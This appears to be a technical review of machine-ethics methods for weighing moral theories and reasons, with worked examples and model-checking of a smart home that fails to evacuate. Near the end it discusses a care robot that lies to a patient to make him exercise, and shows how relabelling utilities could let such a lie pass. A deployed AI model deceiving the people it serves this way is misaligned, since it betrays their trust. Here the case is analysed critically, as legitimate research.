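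The theorem applies to any method that meets two conditions. First, whenever some theory's score for action *a* is higher than some theory's score for action *b*, there must be credences that put *a* above *b*. Second, some context must be able to turn the original credences into any others. A weighted average meets the first condition, and the product and minimum rules both meet the second. A violation can be constructed from theories that all rank *b* above *a*, as long as one theory's score for *a* is higher than another theory's score for *b*. The context then gives nearly all the weight for *a* to the first theory and nearly all the weight for *b* to the second. In the hospital example, these scores are the 3 for the right room and the 1 for the left.

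A violation is only possible if the credences differ between the options in a single choice. If *a* and *b* share the same credences, the difference between their totals is

$$\sum_t c(t)\,t(b)-\sum_t c(t)\,t(a)=\sum_t c(t)\,[\,t(b)-t(a)\,]$$

When every theory prefers *b*, every bracket is positive, so *b* has the higher total. The credences can still change from one choice to the next. A designer who wants to respect unanimity could therefore give each theory a single feature for the whole choice, such as its worst value on any available option. In the example, this value is 0.1 for both theories, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the left room has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.2. But FROBO can then no longer represent a theory as reliable about one room and unreliable about the other.

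Szabo and Modgil interpret the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a flaw. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of male applicants than female applicants, although by their account each department admitted women at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. The arithmetic matches, with the departments corresponding to theories, the admission rates to scores, and the shares of men and women applying to each department to the credences for the two rooms.

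However, the Berkeley case doesn't obviously support FROBO's choice. To find out whether the departments treated women unfairly, one should look at the rates within each department, because the overall rate also reflects where people applied. By analogy, one should trust the agreement between the theories rather than the total of 2.61, which is misleading. The cases also differ in that anyone could count the applicants' choices, whereas a designer has to decide that the credences should differ between rooms.

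A better defence of FROBO's choice is that both theories prefer the left room because of the same unreliable forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence. But the designer could then include that uncertainty in the scores. Suppose there is an even chance that the blockade will end soon, and the two-level theory would give the insulin 0 if it did. That theory's expected score for the left room falls from 4 to 2, below the 3 for the right room. The theories now disagree, and FROBO can save the patient without overruling both of them. A contextual feature may still be useful as a rough substitute when the robot can't estimate the odds.

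Another of Szabo and Modgil's examples suggests that a reasoner should sometimes weight individual reasons rather than whole theories. Sally is using an AI assistant to plan a holiday and prefers Malaga for its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant points out that she has previously insisted on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that cost matters less this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. Szabo and Modgil describe this as a shift of credence from a deontological theory to a consequentialist one, but Sally seems to have given one of her reasons less weight without changing her mind about ethics.

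### Weighing reasons one at a time

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) adopt Tucker's view that each reason has a default weight, which other facts can change. An *amplifier* increases the weight, an *attenuator* reduces it, and an *undercutter* removes it. The reasoner then adds up the weights of the reasons for each action, subtracts the weights of the reasons against it, and chooses the action with the highest total.

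In their example, you have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake she gave you, and your hungry niece is looking at it. Earlier today, your niece stole another child's toy. Then you learn that she sincerely regrets the theft, and your mother releases you from the promise.

| Reason | Default weight | Weight after the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Your promise, for eating the cake | 2 | 0 |
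| Your pleasure, for eating it | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece's hunger, for giving it to her | 3 | 3 |
| Her pleasure, for giving it to her | 2 | 2 |
| The theft, against giving it to her | 3 | 1 |
| *Total for eating it* | *4* | *2* |
| *Total for giving it to her* | *2* | *4* |

The right action changes although every default weight stays the same, and the table shows which facts were responsible.

The house light fits this pattern well. Poor visibility is a reason against switching the light off, and "everyone is asleep" and "the house is empty" each undercut that reason, reducing its weight to 0. The weight is still 0 if both are true, so undercutters can't turn darkness into a benefit the way overlapping corrections did in the utility table.

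Alcaraz and colleagues compare four formulas for applying attenuators. The additive formula subtracts the attenuators' weights from the reason's weight, stopping at 0. The multiplicative formula divides the reason's weight by 1 plus the attenuator's weight, once for each attenuator. The theft has a weight of 3 and the regret a weight of 2, so both formulas leave 1. If the niece had also returned the toy, and that counted as a second attenuator of weight 2, the additive formula would leave 0 and the multiplicative one 1/3. The other two formulas combine these approaches. A modifier can also have its own modifiers, as long as they don't form a loop.

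### Learning the weights from verdicts

Assigning all these weights by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz and colleagues tried to learn them from cases in which the right answer is known. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The program starts with ten candidate sets of weights, each weight between 0 and 5, and scores each set by how many training cases it gets right. It keeps the better sets, swaps some weights between pairs of sets, and occasionally changes a weight at random. It repeats this process for 100 generations.

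The researchers generated a large random network of reasons and modifiers, gave it weights, and drew 500 smaller artificial cases from it, each with five possible actions. They computed the permissible actions, hid the weights, trained the algorithm on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. With 50 reasons and modifiers in the network, the algorithm got roughly 90% of the test cases right, and with 100 it stayed above 80%. Accuracy was above 90% even when the researchers replaced the answers in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones.

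This robustness made them wonder how much the weights were contributing, so they tried giving every reason and modifier the same weight:

| Formula | Learned weights | All weights equal |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| First mixed formula | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Second mixed formula | 94.6% | 72.5% |

Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which facts are reasons, which facts modify them, and in which direction. Alcaraz and colleagues attribute only 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, and these averages suggest even less, between 22 and 28. The algorithm doesn't learn this structure of reasons and modifiers, so somebody has to supply it, and Alcaraz and colleagues suggest asking professional ethicists.

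The test checks only the algorithm's verdicts, not its weights. When the algorithm used one formula and the data came from another, it still got between 93% and 96% of the cases right. It can evidently reproduce verdicts while misrepresenting how context affects the reasons behind them, so the learned weights may not be a reliable statement of values. The verdicts in the data also came from a model with the same structure as the learner, and people's moral judgements may not have that structure. The experiments are still a useful first step, because they show that weights of this kind can be estimated if they exist.

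### Reasons in agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, leaves less room for separate reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a single reward number allows only one respect in which an action can be good or bad. An agent with a separate reward for each value does better, but one prominent design ranks the values in a fixed order, and Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this makes the values' relative importance the same in every context. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a child's welfare doesn't always outweigh a promise. If it did, giving a child a sweet would justify breaking any promise.

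They also stress that a reason doesn't vanish when a stronger one defeats it. The broken promise still explains why you owe your friend an apology. An agent that stores only the final score for each action has no record of the defeated reason.

One way to bring reasons into such an agent is to filter its options before it pursues any reward. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a filter based on the philosopher John Horty's theory of reasons. Each rule links a morally relevant fact to a type of action that the fact favours, and priorities among the rules settle conflicts. For example, "a child is asleep" might favour keeping quiet and "there is a fire" might favour sounding an alarm, with the fire rule taking priority. The agent may then choose only among the permitted actions. The project aims to have the agent learn these rules step by step from a moral judge's feedback. *Integrating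 Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) pursues the same combination of reasons and reward.

Priorities are easier to specify than weights, but Alcaraz and colleagues note that Horty's approach has no natural way to add reasons together, so two modest reasons can't easily combine to outweigh a stronger one.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, rank principles but turn the ranking into weights when the facts are uncertain. Their care robot can answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. Patients might exaggerate if they could declare their own priority, so the robot has only probabilities for how urgent a request is. Each principle that applies in a possible case supports an action with a strength equal to the case's probability times the principle's importance.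 The robot adds these strengths to the action's expected utility.

Suppose answering urgent requests has an importance of 10, recharging before the battery fails has an importance of 2, and the expected utilities are equal. Suppose also that the robot ought to recharge if the request isn't urgent. If the request has a 20% chance of being urgent, answering scores 2 (0.2 × 10) and recharging scores 1.6 (0.8 × 2), so the robot answers. At 10%, answering scores 1 and recharging 1.8, so the robot recharges even though someone may need resuscitation. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the slightest hope of saving a life.

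They also ask whether the order of the principles might depend on the context. They suggest that accepting this would basically mean accepting particularism, the view that no general principles govern what we ought to do and that reasons vary unsystematically from case to case. This seems too strong. The route planner of Rustagi and colleagues orders its objectives differently in a city and on a highway, but it follows a rule that somebody wrote in advance and anyone can inspect. Still, each exception makes the order a little less general, and a designer who keeps adding contexts will eventually have a list of individual verdicts.

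### Looking back from each possible outcome

All the methods so far that use weights add them up. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) compares actions without combining the theories' scores. It implements a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

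Suppose you can either have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend your choice, because you had a good chance of something much better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have to admit you passed up that chance. So you should toss the coin, and you don't need to decide how many apples a holiday is worth.

The program constructs an argument for each possible outcome of each action, claiming that the action was acceptable. An outcome of another action attacks this argument if, according to some theory, two things are true:

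1. The other outcome was better.
2. The other action could be expected to do better at the time.

The program chooses an action that no argument attacks, if there is one. Otherwise it chooses the action most likely to end in an outcome it can defend.

Kolker and colleagues tested this on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and other students' loan records show which book is useful. If the library recommends the book, the student's chance of passing rises from 30% to 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out how the library used their data.

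If only passing matters, the library should recommend the book. The only outcome it can't defend is the student failing after it kept quiet. If passing is worth 1 and discovery has a utility of −5, the expected utility of recommending is 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.3 for keeping quiet, so the library keeps quiet. If discovery has no utility but there is a rule against misusing personal data, recommending breaks the rule in every outcome and is never defensible. Keeping quiet is defensible if the student passes anyway, which has a probability of 0.3, so the library again keeps quiet.

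The last verdict didn't require deciding how much passing an exam is worth relative to privacy, but it also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. It would be the same whether the book raised the chance of passing to 99% or by only one percentage point.

The procedure also departs less from expected utility than it may appear to. Suppose the only theory is utilitarianism, with all utilities on one scale. Nothing can attack the action with the highest expected utility, because no other action could be expected to do better. Every action with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the highest-utility action, and the program can't defend the lower action against that comparison. So with a single theory like this, hypothetical retrospection always selects the action that maximises expected utility. It can give a different answer only when the designer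 adds another theory or, as with apples and holidays, declares some utilities immeasurably greater than others. Kolker and colleagues concede that this declaration becomes hard to justify when the choice is between a tiny chance of a holiday and a free apple every day.

### From single actions to plans

The 2025 planner by Kolker and colleagues, which evaluates Hal's options after he loses his insulin, applies the same test to whole policies. It constructs an argument for each way events could unfold under a policy. Before comparing arguments, it discards each policy that does worse than some other policy by one theory and no better by the rest. This preserves unanimity among the theories, which context-adjusted credences can violate. The theories don't need a common scale, though the utilitarian ones still use expected utility internally.

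In their experiment, one theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only that of his neighbour Carla, whose insulin he might take. Hal is in more danger than she is. If the theories rank equally, he takes the insulin, with a score of 0.109 for outcomes he couldn't defend, where 0 would be ideal. If Carla's theory ranks first, he has to wait at home. Adding an absolute rule against stealing raises the score to 0.237, but he still takes the insulin. A milder rule, which permits stealing with compensation, has him leave as much money as he can and gives a score of 0.147. (The table of results lists Carla's welfare below Hal's in that run, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.)

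Because attacks on an option come from its alternatives, adding an option can change the verdict on the others. Suppose there are three equally ranked theories, two of which prefer policy A to policy B, and the outcomes are certain. A faces an attack from one theory and B from two, so only A is permissible. If we add policy C, and the theories rank the three policies from best to worst as C, A, B; A, B, C; and B, C, A, then each policy faces the same number of attacks and all three are permissible. Adding C has made B permissible, just as adding a bigger piece of cake made it polite to take the medium one.

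The number of possible sequences of events grows exponentially with the length of a plan, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. It solved Hal's problem, which has 286 combinations of state and time, in less than a tenth of a second. A designer who let the ranking of the theories vary with context would need a rule for which ranking applies to a policy that spans several contexts.

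## Checking that the values hold in every context

Values that depend on context need to be checked in every context. A house that evacuates its occupants properly on a weekday afternoon may still fail to do so on a winter night while a parent is wrapping presents. There are too many combinations of circumstances for a person to check by hand, but a program can check them all if the reasoner is simple enough.

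### Every combination and every sequence

A test runs a program in one situation, while *model checking* examines every possible run to see whether a stated property holds in all of them. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. The checker supplies all four combinations of obstacle and path, and confirms that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. A human tester might forget to put an obstacle on the path, but the checker includes that case. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a run that violates the property.

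Dennis and colleagues built JUNO in a framework that includes a model checker called AJPF. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will actually run, and does so before the agent is in use, so it doesn't slow the agent down. For JUNO, AJPF tries every combination of true and false values for the guards and for the conditions of the rules that add beliefs, and every order in which these could change. If six contexts could each be on or off independently, there would be 64 combinations and 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible steps from one to the next. A sequence of steps can go on forever, but there are finitely many states, so the checker can stop following a sequence when it returns to a state it has already explored.

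The property that Dennis and colleagues checked was

$$\Box\,\bigl(B(\text{fire})\Rightarrow\Diamond\,D(\text{evacuate})\bigr)$$

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", *B* means that the agent believes something, and *D* means that it has attempted an action. So the formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. AJPF proved this automatically for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent, whatever else was happening in the household.

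The property is weaker than it may sound. "Eventually" sets no deadline. By contrast, a rule in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) requires an assistive robot to call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm. An attempt to evacuate may also fail. A house that evacuated its residents every ten minutes, whether or not there was a fire, would still satisfy the property, so a reviewer should also check that the house evacuates *only* when it believes there is a fire.

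A property of the form "if there is a fire, then evacuate" is also true of any model in which fires never happen. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) describes this problem in a set of rules about consent and the use of people's financial data. A program confirmed that the rules were consistent, but its example of a system that obeyed them all never collected or used any data. Further tests covered specific violations and confirmed that the rules did allow data collection when it met every requirement. JUNO's proof avoids this problem because the checker makes the fire condition true in some runs.

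### The house that would not evacuate

The proof covered two ethical principles. With a third, the principle of double effect, the same type of house failed to evacuate in a fire. Dennis and Fisher published a simplified version of the model:

```
actions:       turn_lights_on, evacuation_attempt

mechanisms:    lights_on          := turn_lights_on
               people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
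               people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
               danger_in_house    := fire
               people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house

utilities:     u(lights_on) = -1
               u(people_are_safe) = 10

intended:      evacuation_attempt -> people_leave_house
               turn_lights_on     -> lights_on
```

The house can perform either action, both or neither. In a fire, the totals are:

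| Option | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Lights only | −1 | −1 |
| Evacuation attempt only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

People can see their way out without the lights during the day but not at night, so attempting an evacuation at night achieves nothing unless the lights are on. A utilitarian agent would attempt the evacuation in both cases and turn on the lights only at night.

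The principle of double effect comes from Catholic moral theology and concerns actions with both good and bad effects. In JUNO, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action's own utility is at least 0.
2. Every consequence that the agent intends has a utility of at least 0.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one.
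5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

The fourth condition relies on HERA's test for causes. One thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. In a night fire, the house might turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. If the lights were off, people couldn't see, so they wouldn't leave and wouldn't be safe. Having the lights on, worth −1, is therefore a means to people being safe, worth 10. The fourth condition forbids this option, even though its total is 9.

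At night, the other options fail the fifth condition because none of them totals more than 0. When no action is permissible, JUNO does nothing, so the residents stay in a burning house. By day, the lights play no part in the escape, and the fourth condition holds.

The printed model has other problems. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, which has a utility of −1, so the second condition also fails. The intended consequence of an evacuation attempt is that people leave the house, but the model assigns this no utility. If we count it as 0, no intended consequence is positive, so the third condition fails even by day and the house never evacuates anyone. Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure only to the fourth condition, so the full model presumably had different entries.

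Dennis's earlier talk on the example uses yet another set of utilities, in which people leaving the house is worth −1. Leaving is then a negative means to safety in a fire, so the fourth condition forbids the evacuation by day too. (In the household that Dennis and colleagues verified, the fire update raised the utility of leaving to 0.) The talk also gives being able to see a utility of 2 in some contexts. The rule then forbids turning on the lights on an ordinary dark evening, because something worth −1 brings about something worth 2.

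### Where to write the −1

Dennis and Fisher report that the JUNO paper's four authors couldn't agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The designer would set the utility of "lights on" to 0 and add a consequence, "electricity consumed", with a utility of −1. The total for a night evacuation is still 9. If we imagine that no electricity is consumed and leave the rest of the model unchanged, the lights are still on and people still escape. The negative utility now belongs to a side effect, so the fourth condition permits it. The default model in the JUNO paper already assigned the −1 in this way.

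With the printed example, this change isn't enough, because the third condition still fails. The designer also has to make people's safety an intended consequence of evacuating:

| Version of the model | Evacuating by day | Lights and evacuation at night |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | fails condition 3 | fails 2, 3 and 4 |
| Cost moved to electricity | fails 3 | fails 3 |
| Safety intended | permissible | fails 2 and 4 |
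| Both changes | permissible | permissible |

An engineer could object to changing the verdict by moving a number from one line to the next. A bulb shines *because* it consumes electricity, so consumption belongs before the light in the chain of causes, and the rule would then forbid the evacuation again. The best reply is that people mind the bill and the emissions rather than the consumption itself, and these come afterwards and don't help anybody escape.

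But the same move can allow actions that the principle is meant to forbid. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that lies to Mr. Smith, telling him it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie motivates him, and he becomes healthier. His false belief is worth −1 and his health 5, and the fourth condition forbids the lie because the false belief gets him to exercise. A designer could set the false belief to 0 and add a further consequence, "Mr. Smith has been wronged", with a utility of −1, and the robot could then lie to him.

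Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot discusses a case in which explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man blow him up to get out. They might claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect, but few people would accept this. The electricity bill seems separate enough from the light, and the wrong done to Mr. Smith doesn't seem separate from deceiving him. The five conditions don't include a test for this difference, so the designer has to judge it when drawing the causal model.

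Another option is to change the ethical principle during a fire. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, proposed that robots use different principles in different contexts, with a strict one for most civilian work and less strict ones for disasters. A house that became utilitarian in a fire would turn on the lights and evacuate. Bentzen acknowledged that precise criteria for telling such contexts apart are difficult to find. With this option, mistaking one context for another would change the whole method of judging actions as well as a few utilities.

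### What people can approve

This case led Dennis and Fisher to conclude that approval by stakeholders, the people whose values the system should reflect, doesn't prove that an encoding is correct. Even the people who wrote the system had missed the problem. Each entry in the model looks reasonable: lights use resources, safety matters far more, and people need to see to get out. "Don't use bad means to good ends" also sounds like a rule that a sensible person would accept.

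Translating the model into plain English probably wouldn't help much. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether specifications for robots playing capture the flag guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or were impossible to satisfy. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Showing the specification as a formula, in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

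They also tended to approve specifications they should have rejected, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. They usually recognised a valid specification, but when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident. A utility table is easier to read than a formula about time, so the 45% may not apply to the smart home, but the tendency to approve is still a good reason not to rely on a signature.

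Rules written by experts in ethics or law also need checking. Kolyakov and colleagues had eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a doctor, write rules for various systems. Their program found 40 problems in the 233 rules. In one example from their paper, a smoke alarm goes off while someone is lying on the floor and hasn't agreed to a call for help, and one rule requires a response that another rule blocks.

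Stakeholders can probably contribute more by judging specific cases. Anybody can reject "In a fire at night, the house does nothing" without understanding causal models. A model checker can supply such cases as counterexamples, and HERA can identify which condition an action violated, so the designer knows where to look. How the cases are presented also matters. When Kolyakov and colleagues removed irrelevant facts from their program's reports, all four people who tried the new version resolved problems faster, although some of the improvement came from better editing tools.

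### Correct reasoning and correct values

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth proving into two kinds: those that show the program applies its ethical theory correctly, and those that show the theory and values give the right verdicts in chosen scenarios.

They illustrate the first kind with a robot that follows Asimov's laws to keep a person away from danger. For every pair of possible tasks, the checker tried all three results under each law (the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal). With three tasks and three laws, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The check confirmed that the robot chose a task that was worse for its own safety only when the alternatives did worse on a higher law. In a later talk, *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, Dennis added that the robot is certain to choose some task only if the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if A is better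 than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The house that would not evacuate could pass every check of this kind, because it applied the five conditions exactly as written. The fault can be found only by testing a scenario, and someone has to decide the right verdict beforehand. This is easy for a fire but hard for a trolley problem, where people disagree. Checking the evacuation property is a scenario test, and so is a check on the low-fuel aircraft in which Dennis and Fisher varied the available landing sites and confirmed that it would land on a road only if there was no empty field.

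Dennis's later talk mentions another type of property, whether a reasoner that is unsure about ethics can avoid "fanaticism", in which an improbable theory determines every choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao used a logic of obligations and time to verify fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Dennis points out that machine ethics still has no standard set of properties or test cases, so each team has to choose its own.

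### A checklist for reviewers

For a reasoner whose values change with the context, the following questions are a reasonable start. JUNO's evacuation proof answers some of them.

1. *Can two guards be true together and set the same value differently?* JUNO's proof includes overlapping contexts, so it would expose a clash that prevented an evacuation. It wouldn't expose one that affected only the lights or the games console, which is why JUNO also needs its separate consistency condition. Reading the rules carefully isn't a substitute. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), a program found 20 conflicts in rules that people had already reviewed by hand, and each arose only in very limited circumstances.

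2. *What happens in a context that nobody listed?* The proof covers the case in which every guard is false and only the default values apply. It doesn't cover dangers that the model leaves out. If there is no guard for a gas leak, the checker never tries one.

3. *Can the reasoner's own actions change the context?* The checker tries every sequence of contexts, whatever caused the changes, so the evacuation property holds even if the house has just woken everybody up. But the proof doesn't show whether the house *should* have woken them. A change can also interrupt something already in progress. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient outdoors when the patient's consent changes. Continuing would violate the new consent, stopping would abandon the monitoring, and the controller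 gets stuck.

4. *What if the reasoner is wrong or unsure about the context?* The property begins with the agent's *belief* that there is a fire, so the proof doesn't cover a broken smoke alarm. It does cover wrong beliefs about the other contexts, but only up to the attempt. Suppose a utilitarian agent uses the model from the double-effect example and its clock is stuck on "day". In a night fire, it would attempt the evacuation with the lights off to save 1 point, and nobody would be able to see the way out. The property would still be true.

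5. *Does any verdict change if someone multiplies all the utilities in force in one context by ten?* If so, the reasoner needs a common scale. JUNO's proof doesn't test this, but the utilitarian agent would pass. A double-effect agent would too, because all five conditions depend only on whether a number is above, below or equal to 0.

6. *Which values must never change?* The reviewer should write each of these as a property and check it in every context, as Dennis and colleagues did for evacuation. This is what their proof covers best, but it protects the verdict and not the number behind it. If someone reduced the utility of safety from 50 to 2, evacuating sleepers would score 1 instead of 49, and the house would still do it. A later update that added a cost of 2 would then keep them inside. The team therefore has to repeat the check after every edit. For systems that learn their users'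 values, Dennis and Fisher suggest that the system itself could repeat the check against standard scenarios while it runs, and warn people when the new values fail.
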